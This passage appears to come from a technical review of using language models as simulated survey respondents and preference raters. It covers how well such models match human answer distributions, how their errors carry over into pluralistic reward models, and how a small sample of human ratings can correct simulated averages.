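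The most demanding test covered 12 questions from 2016. For each question, GPT-3 predicted a person's answer from their real answers to the other 11. The researchers measured how closely each pair of questions was related using Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated answers and 1 when one answer determines the other. On average, GPT-3's associations were only 0.026 weaker than the human ones.

This average makes GPT-3 look more accurate than it is, because associations that are too strong cancel out ones that are too weak. If we ignore the direction of the errors, the published values imply an average error of about 0.065 on the 90 comparisons that don't involve age, where the human associations average only 0.15. The comparisons with age match closely, but that may be weak evidence of accuracy. If the analysis treated each year of age as a separate category, then with 73 ages and 1,782 respondents,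 even a question unrelated to age would score about √(72 / 1,782) ≈ 0.20. The human values for age are all close to that, between 0.18 and 0.25.

The test also can't show whether GPT-3 could invent a coherent person, because it always worked from 11 of a real person's answers. It had those answers even when the researchers compared the generated answers only with one another and found a similar pattern. GPT-3 also got some totals badly wrong. Among its simulated voters, 52% chose someone other than Trump or Clinton, compared with 8% of real voters.

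### A less favorable replication

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, reached a more negative conclusion with ChatGPT 3.5, an instruction-tuned model. They simulated each of 7,530 ANES respondents about 30 times and compared real and simulated ratings of warmth toward 11 groups, such as Muslims and conservatives, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The average scores were close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, which could mislead someone planning a survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in partisan hostility since 2012, a researcher would need 129 respondents according to the human data but only 16 according to the simulated data.

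The simulated data reproduced the relationships between people's traits and their feelings less accurately than the averages. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and simulated data, and 48% of the coefficients differed significantly. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign, which is about 15% of all the coefficients. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Party had too strong an effect, and simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. A prompt with only political traits was about as accurate as one with the full profile, so the other traits added little accuracy.

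The results also changed over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June scores closely followed the April ones, with a slope of 0.93. OpenAI updated the model on June 25. In July the slope was 0.75, because the coldest scores had risen and the warmest had fallen. A developer who validates a simulated pool on a hosted model may therefore have to revalidate it after every update.

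The two studies differ in ways that could explain their different conclusions. GPT-3 was a base model, and in the most demanding test it was given people's real answers to other questions, whereas ChatGPT was given only their traits. The studies also measured different relationships, and a simulation could reproduce either without the other. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) calls a match in the correlations between answers "association fidelity" and a match in how traits predict answers "transfer fidelity".

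### Answers that go together too well

Psychological questionnaires are useful for testing patterns across questions because they group questions into scales that measure different things. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined the answers of 37 models to 68 questions about work. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers was 55% of the human figure on a questionnaire about job performance and 47% on one about engagement with work. The models' answers were also more closely correlated than people's, and scales that are distinct in people merged into a single general dimension.

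The paper attributes the strong correlations to the low variance, but low variance alone wouldn't cause them, because a correlation is already adjusted for how much each answer varies. More likely, the models lose the variation specific to each question but keep an overall attitude, so a simulated employee who is positive about one part of the job is positive about all of it.

A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reports that the median correlation between questions was 0.36 in simulated samples and 0.22 among 263 people. Samples from what it calls decision models were closer, at 0.28, but most still followed one general direction. Correlations can also have roughly the right average strength but connect the wrong questions.

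### Whether the pool contains someone like each person

Correlations describe pairs of questions, not whole people. Kumagae and Kaneko propose a measure called the respondent coverage gap (RCG), which tests whether the simulated pool contains someone similar to each real respondent. They define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. On an ordered scale, a difference counts as a fraction of the scale's length. For unordered options, it counts as 0 or 1. They find the nearest simulated person for each real one, take the 95th percentile of these distances, and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors:

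RCG = d₉₅(human → nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human).

A value of 1 means the simulated pool covers people as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean some people have no close match.

In September 2026, Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on 100 questions from the ANES and 100 from the US part of the World Values Survey. Each model simulated groups of 100 people who shared up to eight traits. The prompt for each question included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers, so the answers could depend on one another. The table compares the models with three references. "Independent draws" picks each answer at random from the distribution of human answers to that question and ignores the person's other answers. The Gaussian copula is a statistical method that also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

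| Source of the pool | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| A separate human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that makes no attempt to produce coherent people, mainly because the models got the totals for individual questions wrong. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers to match the human totals, every model beat independent draws. The size of that lead roughly measures how much useful structure the models contributed. It was 0.01 to 0.03 on the World Values Survey and 0.02 to 0.07 on the ANES, compared with 0.12 and 0.16 for the copula.

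Llama's simulated people stayed close to typical respondents and left unusual ones without a match, while on the ANES, Qwen and GPT-5.4 nano produced combinations of answers that were unusually far from any real person's. Results improved slowly as the pools grew. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three of the open models still scored 1.09 to 1.13 on part of the World Values Survey data, while independent draws reached 1.00.

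The references had an advantage because they were fitted to the same people they were tested on. Fitting them to different people barely changed the ranking, although Llama then tied with independent draws on the ANES. Stronger setups helped the models more than this change did. All six models improved when the prompt included all of a simulated person's earlier answers, and the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly beat independent draws on the ANES, but no setup matched the copula.

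Some correlation measures miss these failures. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares correlations between the average answers of demographic groups. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that randomly swapping answers among people in the same group never changes this score, because the group averages stay the same. Independent draws scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human data.

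The coverage gap has a limitation too, since it doesn't measure how common each kind of person is. In the two-question example, the pool with unrelated answers contains an exact match for everyone in the other pool, even though half of its members match nobody in that pool. A developer would also need to check the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) proposes a remedy that addresses both the totals and the structure. A trained model generates each simulated person's answers as a linked set, and the method then weights the sets so that the pool matches estimated population totals. Training the model requires complete sets of answers from real people.

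### Country averages and individual attitudes

A model can reproduce differences between groups while capturing almost nothing about the individuals in them. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions using profiles built from 20 facts about each person.

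For each question, Wang correlated the simulated and real averages across countries, and Qwen's median correlation was 0.44. Within countries, the median correlation between people's simulated and real answers never exceeded 0.03 for either model. A regression fitted to the real answers reached 0.21 with only five demographic facts.

Most of the success with averages came from including the country's name in the profile. With only age, birth year and gender, the median correlation across countries was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and adding further details did not consistently improve it. Averaging the real results from neighboring countries ranked countries about as well (0.55) and estimated their actual levels with less than a third of the model's error.

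A single correlation over all countries and questions would have hidden much of this. It was high (0.82) because questions with longer scales have higher averages in both the real and simulated data. Yet Qwen ranked countries in the wrong order on 11 questions. On ten of these, the numbers ran opposite to the wording, so a higher number meant, for example, less interest in politics. Most prompts gave only the range of numbers. In a follow-up with 22 questions, describing the ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem.

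Qwen did well on trust in institutions and poorly on household income and on how safe people feel walking after dark. Wang suggests that models reproduce what is publicly said about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves, though the experiment can't separate the two.

### Predicting unseen answers in Taiwan

Ku and colleagues gave models much more information about each person. Their data came from a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. Three open models received a respondent's answers to 28 questions, along with five demographic facts, and predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions. To do well, a model must capture which opinions tend to go together.

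The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, predicted 52.1% of answers correctly. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. Ku and colleagues emphasize how close these figures are, since the model had no training examples from this survey. But the prompt included the population's distribution of answers to each question, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 46.6%. Qwen's improvement over that baseline was just under half the random forest's. The random forest, however, lost more of the human variation than Qwen did.

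The models did best on questions closely tied to party. When asked which party would best improve welfare, their accuracy averaged 67%, about the same as the random forest's. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, their accuracy averaged 23%, compared with 56% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues suggest that the 11-point scale made this question hard and that safety training may have made the models evasive. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest predicted answers on the same scale. Removing the safety training raised one model's accuracy on this question and lowered another's.

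### From survey answers to ratings

Some of these findings should also apply to ratings of model outputs. Rating each response in a separate call has the same effect as asking each survey question separately. Unlabeled scales and model updates could also change the ratings, since both affect how a model answers prompts in general.

The successes may transfer less well to judgments of model outputs. Surveys ask a limited number of questions, often repeat them for decades, and cover subjects that people constantly discuss online. A model can learn from that discussion which opinions go together. A developer's prompts and responses are new each time, so no record exists of who preferred which response. Party affiliation also accounted for much of the success in the American and Taiwanese studies, and it has no obvious equivalent when people choose between two explanations of a math problem.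 GPT-3's weak results for independents may be a better guide to such choices than its results for strong partisans.

The statistical repairs are also harder to apply. Both the copula and the adjustment of totals need human answers to the same questions. Survey researchers can often take these from an earlier round, but a new chatbot response has no earlier ratings.

Ratings could be easier to simulate than survey answers in one respect, because the response being rated is in the prompt. Its length and tone are directly available to the model, and a simulated rater with a stated preference for brevity can apply it to any new pair of responses. Human ratings may also have less structure than survey answers. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from modeling personal tastes in two datasets of chatbot preferences, so leaving such tastes out of a simulated pool might matter little there.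 Safety ratings seem to be different, since Orlikowski and colleagues predicted them better when their model was given the annotator's identity.

Researchers could use DICES-350, in which 104 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, to test whether simulated raters agree and disagree in the same patterns as human raters. They would subtract each conversation's average rating, so that shared reactions to obviously unsafe replies don't dominate the correlations, and then correlate the remaining ratings for each of the 5,356 pairs of raters. With 350 conversations, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to reveal clear groups of raters who judge alike. Repeating this on the simulated ratings would show whether the pool contains similar groups of similar sizes.

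## What a reward model learns from simulated raters

A reward model's only information about people comes from its training ratings, so errors in a simulated pool carry over into its scores. Some errors distort the pooled score, while others barely change it but distort the separate scores for groups or individuals. Most of the evidence here concerns chatbot responses. The simulated raters and judges range from GPT-4 and older OpenAI models in 2023 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026.

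### From a vote share to a score

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60/40 split gives a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If a simulated pool splits 95/5 on the same pair, the gap is ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94, about seven times as large. Both pools prefer response 1, so a developer who checks only which response wins would miss this difference.

The size of the gap matters when one quality has to be weighed against another. Suppose a factual error lowers a response's score by 1 point. Response 1 with an error would then score 0.59 below response 2 under the human gap, but 1.94 above it under the simulated gap. A chatbot trained with the simulated gap therefore learns to favor the popular style even when it comes with an error.

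The gap also affects how often the chatbot gives the less popular response. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving away from its original behavior during training. If both responses were equally likely at the start and the penalty has strength β, the best the chatbot can do is to make response 1 more likely than response 2 by a factor of

exp(gap / β).

At β = 1, the chatbot gives response 1 as often as the raters chose it, which is 60% of the time with the human reward gap and 95% with the simulated one. At β = 0.2, which lets reward influence its replies more, it gives response 2 about 12% of the time with the human gap and once in 2.5 million replies with the simulated one.

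The same error affects a pluralistic method in a different form. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a separate chatbot for each reward function in its set. In a set of 20 functions, eight would score response 2 higher if the set were calibrated to the human votes, but only one would if it were calibrated to the simulated votes.

### Losing a group or exaggerating it

Suppose 70% of users belong to a group that prefers response 1 at a rate of 0.9, and the other 30% prefer it at a rate of 0.2. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which gives a score gap of 0.80. Separate reward models would learn gaps of 2.20 for the larger group and −1.39 for the smaller one. The table compares these gaps with those a reward model would learn from three faulty pools.

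| Pool | Pooled rate | Pooled gap | Larger group's gap | Smaller group's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.69 | 0.80 | 2.20 | −1.39 |
| Everyone has the larger group's views | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Right total, no difference between groups | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exaggerated difference (0.99 and 0.02) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 4.60 | −3.89 |

With accurate group scores, a chatbot could give each group its favorite response, and 87% of users would get the one they prefer. If everyone gets response 1, that share drops to 69%, and the whole loss falls on the smaller group. A simulated pool that shows no difference between the groups causes this loss even though its pooled score is exactly right. Chua and colleagues similarly argue that methods designed for diversity can still fail to be pluralistic if they end by selecting a single target.

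Exaggeration barely changes the pooled score, but it can mislead a developer who tries to protect the smaller group. Suppose the developer measures how far each response falls below each group's favorite, then picks the response whose larger shortfall is smallest. A compromise response falls 2 points below the favorite in both groups. In the real scores, response 1 falls 1.39 points short for the smaller group and 0 for the larger group, so it beats the compromise. In the exaggerated scores, it falls 3.89 points short for the smaller group, so the developer picks the compromise even though both groups would have preferred response 1.

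### Random flips in AlpacaFarm

Adding random noise is the simplest way to make a simulated pool disagree more. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator of RLHF they built so researchers could compare training methods cheaply before paying for human ratings. They created 13 simulated annotators by combining several OpenAI models with prompts that differed in format, batch size and worked examples. For the training data, they also flipped 25% of the preferences at random. All the chatbots they trained were based on LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023.

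The simulator ranked training methods almost as human data did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 without existing models such as GPT-4, which the team evaluated but did not train. The simulated win rates were less accurate. The best training method, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, beat a reference model 47% of the time in the simulated pipeline and 55% of the time in the human one.

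The added variability was important for reproducing reward over-optimization. A chatbot that trains for long enough against an imperfect reward model begins to exploit the model's errors, so its score keeps rising while people like its responses less. Dubois and colleagues observed this decline with human ratings and with their noisy pool. It did not appear when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the ratings, so a researcher relying on those ratings would have wrongly concluded that training could continue much longer.

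Agreement with people would not have revealed this problem, because the single prompt matched the human majority at least as often as the pool of 13 did. The difference was in how often one vote departed from the majority of three:

| Annotators | Rate of departure from the majority |
|---|---|
| People | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated annotators | 0.26 |
| 13 simulated annotators with 25% flips | 0.43 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |

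Over-optimization was strongest with both the flips and the 13 annotators, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone. So this effect of human disagreement apparently doesn't require raters with different tastes.

The chatbot trained on the noisy pool did worse in human evaluation than those trained on the other ratings. It won 43% of comparisons, about the same as before the training (44%), while the one trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50% and the one trained on human ratings won 55%. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy pool for research on training methods and a single consistent annotator for a chatbot that people will use. Neither suits a pluralistic reward model, because a single annotator provides only one set of preferences and the added noise doesn't reflect differences in preference.

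### Why flips can't supply minority views

Flipping a share f of the votes turns a preference rate p into

p′ = f + (1 − 2f)p.

With f = 0.25, this becomes p′ = 0.25 + 0.5p. In the earlier pool, everyone has the larger group's views and prefers response 1 at a rate of 0.9. Flipping a quarter of the votes lowers that rate to 0.70, very close to the real 0.69, so the pool now has about the right amount of disagreement. But it still contains nobody with the smaller group's views, and the flips affect both groups equally, so the smaller group's gap is 0.85 when it should be −1.39.

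The same flips also create disagreement where people have none. If everyone rejects a response that contains a dangerous error, a quarter of the simulated votes will favor it. Because each flip is independent, raters who dissent together on one pair are no more likely than other raters to dissent on the next, so a method that searches the ratings for groups with shared tastes would find none in the flips.

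Flips do imitate people's inconsistency with themselves. A simulated rater with a fixed opinion and a 25% chance of a flip gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time, not far from the 68% measured in people. Flips add V_self but not V_person or V_group. Dubois and colleagues say that the pools with and without flips represent the same underlying preferences.

The human benchmark couldn't have exposed missing minority views very well either. The researchers recruited 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed with their ratings more than 70% of the time, which removed the people most likely to hold different views.

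### Preferences that PERSONA assumes

Profiles are a more promising source of minority views than noise. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used them in *PERSONA* to build a large public dataset for pluralistic alignment. They drew demographic facts for 1,586 personas from US census microdata, added personality traits, and had GPT-4 write details such as lifestyle. The prompts were 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 had classified as likely to divide people.

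For each persona and prompt, GPT-4 first answered without seeing the persona's profile, then rewrote its answer to reflect the persona's values. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers, so no human or simulated rater had to choose between the two. It contains 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total. When GPT-4 did choose between the answers while playing the persona, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time.

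That 96% mostly confirms that GPT-4 can identify answers it wrote to suit a persona. The design also makes a generic answer lose every comparison, so a reward model could score well by favoring whichever answer looks tailored, without learning how two personas would differ over the same pair. For a question about a tax deadline, for example, real users may well prefer the generic answer.

Castricato and colleagues also checked the simulation against people. They showed each of 20 personas to four participants, 80 in total, who answered ten questions as that persona would. GPT-4's agreement with the participants (Cohen's kappa) was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which they call substantial, although elsewhere in the paper they rank GPT-4 below Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

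The check compares how human participants and GPT-4 role-play the same profile. If a profile describes a 67-year-old retired nurse in rural Kansas, a 25-year-old participant and GPT-4 may both decide that she would prefer a traditional answer. They would then agree perfectly even if most such nurses preferred something else. A direct test would recruit people who fit the profiles and ask for their own preferences.

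Other evidence suggests that shared guesses are a real risk. In the test by Dong and colleagues, crowd workers and GPT-4 were both often wrong about real people's survey answers. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated preferences about designs with those of real participants. Detailed personas modeled on those participants produced preferences very similar to those of generic personas with no features, and did not systematically improve the simulation.

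### Circular tests

In *PERSONA*, GPT-4 filtered the profiles, chose the prompts, wrote both answers and judged the results. A reward model trained on such data and tested on more of it can get an excellent score that says little about people. Suppose it matches the simulated raters on 95% of pairs and its errors are unrelated to theirs. If the simulated raters match real people on 80% of pairs, the reward model matches people on

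0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%.

If the simulated raters match people on only 60%, the figure falls to 59%. The test score is 95% in both cases.

The errors may be related, because models can share a bias toward their own writing habits. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote responses personalized with facts about real users. Three human annotators and the same five models then compared these responses with generic ones. The human annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. All five models gave higher average ratings than the annotators did, and the highest rank correlation between any model's ratings and the human ratings was only about 0.37.

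Part of the difference came from phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning...", which mention a fact about the user without making the answer more useful. Models that used such mentions more often when writing also rewarded them more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though the sample was only five models. This pattern makes a circular test dangerous. If one model supplies both the training responses and the ratings, the reward model can learn to score these mentions highly, and a test judged by the same model will show this as an improvement. Human annotators were almost indifferent to the mentions, but they were judging on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have reacted differently.

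Using judges from another company may not remove the circularity. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses to each of many open-ended prompts from 25 models. Nearly all the responses to a request for a metaphor about time described it as either a river or a weaver. Models that write such similar responses may also judge responses similarly.

One experiment in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) used eight public reward models to simulate both the raters and the test users. This tests whether a method can adapt to an unfamiliar scoring function, but not whether people differ in the ways that reward models do.

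*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes evidence from both simulated and real users. GPT-4 labeled an average of 7,645 pairs for each synthetic persona. A "gold" reward model trained on those labels and a GPT-based judge then compared the personalized chatbot with the ordinary version, and the personalized one won 61% to 63% of the time. Kim and colleagues also tested how well their method predicted the choices of six real PRISM users. It still worked with 40 examples per person, while conventional reward models did little better than chance. But those users never judged the chatbot's new responses, so the win rates apply only to personas. The researchers acknowledge this and call for benchmarks in which real users return to rate the output.

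### Trained on simulated users, tested on real ones

Two studies did take this step. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a small Llama model to infer a user's taste from a few of their choices and write a response to suit it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learned a set of shared reward scores from simulated users, then fitted personal weights for each real user. The win rates below are against non-personalized responses.

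| Study | Simulated users created | Real people tested | Wins with simulated users | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 1,500 | 50 | 82.6% | 68% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 84 | 28 | 83–85% | 67% |

The methods kept roughly half of their advantage over an even split when they were tested on real people instead of simulated raters. In the study by Shenfeld and colleagues, each volunteer made 15 comparisons to fit their weights and 15 more for the test. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate was 57% to 77%.

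Neither result proves that the responses fit the individual. A response tailored to one person might beat the default because most people like it better. Singh and colleagues give us reason to suspect this. With simulated users, a model trained on the same kind of simulated preferences but without personalization won 72.4% of comparisons. The human study didn't include that model. In that study, the personalized model beat another model trained on the simulated data 72% of the time, but that other model had learned only to imitate preferred responses. Showing participants responses tailored to somebody else would have been a better control.

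Still, simulated users can plausibly help here even when the pool has the wrong proportions of preferences. In the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, simulated users supply the dimensions along which tastes vary, such as short versus long or formal versus informal, and the real person's comparisons determine the weights. It therefore doesn't matter if too many simulated users prefer long answers. But if none of them cares about, for example, the role of religion in an answer, the reward model would have no score for it, and no number of comparisons from a religious user could add one.

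Singh and colleagues deliberately made their simulated users more consistent. When a description was too vague to settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a trait to the description that would justify the same choice next time. This reduced the average entropy of repeated labels from 0.64 to 0.13. If all pairs were equally uncertain, a simulated user judging the same pair repeatedly would go from splitting about 66/34 to about 97/3. A real person that consistent would give the same answer twice 94% of the time. They also regenerated data when the simulated users disagreed with one another too much.

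Such data are poor evidence of how much people disagree, but they can still be good training material. Similarly, the consistent GPT-4 annotator in *AlpacaFarm* produced a better chatbot than the realistic noisy pool. The success is limited to the topics the study covered. Singh and colleagues left out questions about values and concentrated on recommendations, such as films and travel, where simulated tastes are less likely to misrepresent a group.

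Shenfeld and colleagues also report win rates of 77% to 80% on PRISM, using human prompts but simulated preferences. Their method needs several people's ratings of each response, which PRISM lacks, so they had language models supply 50 ratings per prompt, following *PERSONA*'s procedure.

### Reward models and repeated human ratings

None of these studies trained the same pluralistic reward model once on simulated ratings and once on repeated human ratings, then compared the two versions against new people. Separate experiments on human ratings suggest that human data alone don't solve the problem.

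When Singh and colleagues trained their method on PRISM's real ratings, it predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for a model without personalization. This is hard to reconcile with what Eldagla and colleagues found, which is that personal weights gave no reliable gain on PRISM. The two methods differ, and overlap in the data might also contribute to the discrepancy. Pairs from one PRISM conversation can share responses, so if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the choice between A and C is easy to predict without knowing their general taste.

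Zhang and colleagues trained three small reward models on their annotators' ratings of personalized responses, and the models' correlation with human ratings reached only about 0.3. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.325. Averaging the ratings of three such annotators would remove some of the noise, and a perfect predictor of the average could reach a correlation of about 0.77, so the reward models fell well short of that limit. They did no better than the strongest untrained judges.

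Existing reward models also do worse where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. Scores from six leading reward models correlated less with the average human rating on the most disputed items than on the full set. Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect reward model, because average ratings are noisier when raters disagree, and they differ less from one another when the selected responses are similar. The test also compares model scores only with the average, so it can't show whether a model can predict that a response divides people.

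Wang and colleagues trained their diffusion reward model on 569,000 examples from public datasets and compared the full distribution of its reward samples with that of the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. The baseline gave every response the same distribution, based on all the ratings together. Lower distances are better. The first measure is earth mover's distance, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Attribute and measure | Diffusion reward model | Same distribution for every response |
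|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, earth mover's distance | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness, total variation distance | 0.454 | 0.506 |
| Correctness, earth mover's distance | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness, total variation distance | 0.503 | 0.497 |

The model clearly learned something about individual responses, but its total variation distance was only slightly better than the baseline's for helpfulness and no better for correctness. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, the baseline did better for correctness. HelpSteer2's small panels add noise to all these distances, so even a perfect model would not score 0.

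The diffusion model also produced distributions with separate peaks more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so on 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings, and on 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate peaks are a weak sign of a real division, since they are common even when raters nearly agree.

Predicting the distribution helps a pluralistic chatbot only if later training uses it. When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with their reward model, they averaged the samples into one score. To choose among several finished responses, they also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average, which slightly improved accuracy on benchmarks. This penalty makes sense when the spread signals a possible mistake, but when the spread reflects different values, it lowers the score of a response that divides people, even if one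 group strongly prefers that response.

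## Correcting simulated ratings with human ones

A simulated pool can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce any individual's ratings. If a developer needs only a group's average rating, a model's direct estimate can be more accurate than the average from a handful of the group's members. The developer can then use a modest number of human ratings to remove much of the model's remaining error. The evidence comes from ratings of toxicity, offensiveness, politeness and chatbot safety, and from opinion surveys, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

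### When a model beats a small panel

The strongest case for simulated raters appears in *From Fallback to Frontline*. It treats people and models as competing ways to estimate the same number, such as the share of women who would call a comment toxic. If a developer averages k estimates, the expected squared error is

error = b² + cV + (1 − c)V / k.

Here b is the bias, V is the variance of a single estimate, and c is the correlation between the estimates' errors. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term. When randomly chosen women rate the comment for themselves, their ratings have no bias and independent errors, so the error is V / k, which is large when k is small.

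Suppose women's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, and a model always gives the same estimate of their average, which is off by 0.08. The model's squared error is 0.08² = 0.0064. The average of nine women's ratings has a higher expected squared error, 0.25² / 9 ≈ 0.0069, so it takes ten women to get below the model's error, with 0.00625. When people disagree more, it takes more raters. If yes-or-no votes split evenly, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a model that is off by 0.08 is still more accurate than the average of 39 raters, but not of 40.

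This comparison covers one comment at a time. If the model is off by 0.08 in the same direction on 1,000 comments, its average is still off by 0.08. With five new raters per comment, the sampling error of the human average falls to 0.25 / √5,000 ≈ 0.004. Similarly, a reward model trained on many items can average out much of the noise in human ratings but will learn a consistent bias.

The researchers tested their argument on 120 online comments. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own rating of each comment. Other people and the models estimated what percentage of each group would call it toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Human estimators tended to guess too low, and women were much worse at estimating men's views than men were.

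According to the paper, a model is likely to estimate a group's ratings more accurately than human annotators when the group is broad or varied, when the budget allows only a few ratings, or when the only available annotators are from outside the group. Members of the group are likely to be more accurate when it is narrow and cohesive or rare in the training data. On DICES-350, models generally made larger errors for narrower groups, such as college-educated Black and Latina women. Part of that increase may come from the human averages, which are noisier when fewer raters belong to the group. Several models, however, made smaller errors for Gen Z men with at most a high-school education than for Gen Z as a whole.

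A model can estimate each group's average rating well just by knowing how toxic people in general find a comment. To check for this, the researchers correlated the estimated differences between groups with the real ones. For the difference between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people estimated their own group's views and 0.05 to 0.08 for three models, including GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort. For the difference between men and women, it was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people estimating their own group's views, a gap that could be due to chance. A pluralistic reward model needs these differences between groups, so accuracy on the averages alone can be misleading.

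Letting a model reason first sometimes made its estimates worse. Qwen3 32B reasoned that a comment including "MEN ARE TRASH" did not target non-binary people and predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. Ni and colleagues saw similar behavior in DeepSeek-R1, which applied the guidelines itself instead of predicting how people would vote.

### Why the argument stops at the average

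The model does better in this comparison because its estimates barely vary, which is a defect in a pool that is supposed to disagree. For a single yes-or-no question, the average determines the split, so it can still serve as a soft label. On a longer scale, different splits can produce the same average. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

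In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used simulated participants to repeat nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the original effects, but the distribution of their answers often differed from people's, in large part because the spread was wrong.

### Adding a human subsample

Developers usually don't know a model's bias in advance, but they can estimate it from a small human sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. For ratings, it works as follows:

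1. Have the model rate every item, and average its ratings.
2. Pick some of the items at random and have people rate them.
3. On those items, subtract the model's rating from the human one, and average the differences.
4. Add that average difference to the model's overall average.

Suppose a model rates 10,000 responses, with an average of 0.70. People rate 200 of the same responses. On those 200, the human average is 0.58 and the model's is 0.69. The human average is 0.11 lower, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59.

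The method assumes nothing about how the model works or how accurate it is, but the human-rated items must be a random sample of all the items, or the developer must know each item's chance of selection and weight the ratings accordingly. The model must rate the human-rated items in the same way as the rest, and must not have learned from the human ratings used for the correction. The human raters must also represent the target population. If they are all crowd workers in one country, the corrected figure estimates the average for those crowd workers.

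Better prompts and fine-tuning can make simulated ratings more accurate, but they can't replace correcting those ratings with human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that making a simulation more human-like does not by itself justify conclusions about people.

### What a poor simulation costs

A constant bias costs nothing, because the correction removes it completely. What matters is whether the simulated ratings rise and fall with the human ones. If H is a human rating, M is the model's rating, people rate n items and the model's average comes from N other items, the variance of the corrected estimate is

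λ² Var(M) / N + Var(H − λM) / n.

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The simple method above uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the model. If the model's ratings vary as much as people's but are unrelated to them, Var(H − M) is twice Var(H), and using λ = 1 makes the margin of error about 40% wider than using the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing λ from the data, so that a useless model gets a weight near zero.

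With the best λ and a very large N, the variance falls to (1 − r²) Var(H) / n, where r is the correlation between human and simulated ratings. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 human ratings combined with simulated ones are as precise as about 104 human ratings alone. The equivalent number is 133 at a correlation of 0.5 and 278 at 0.8.

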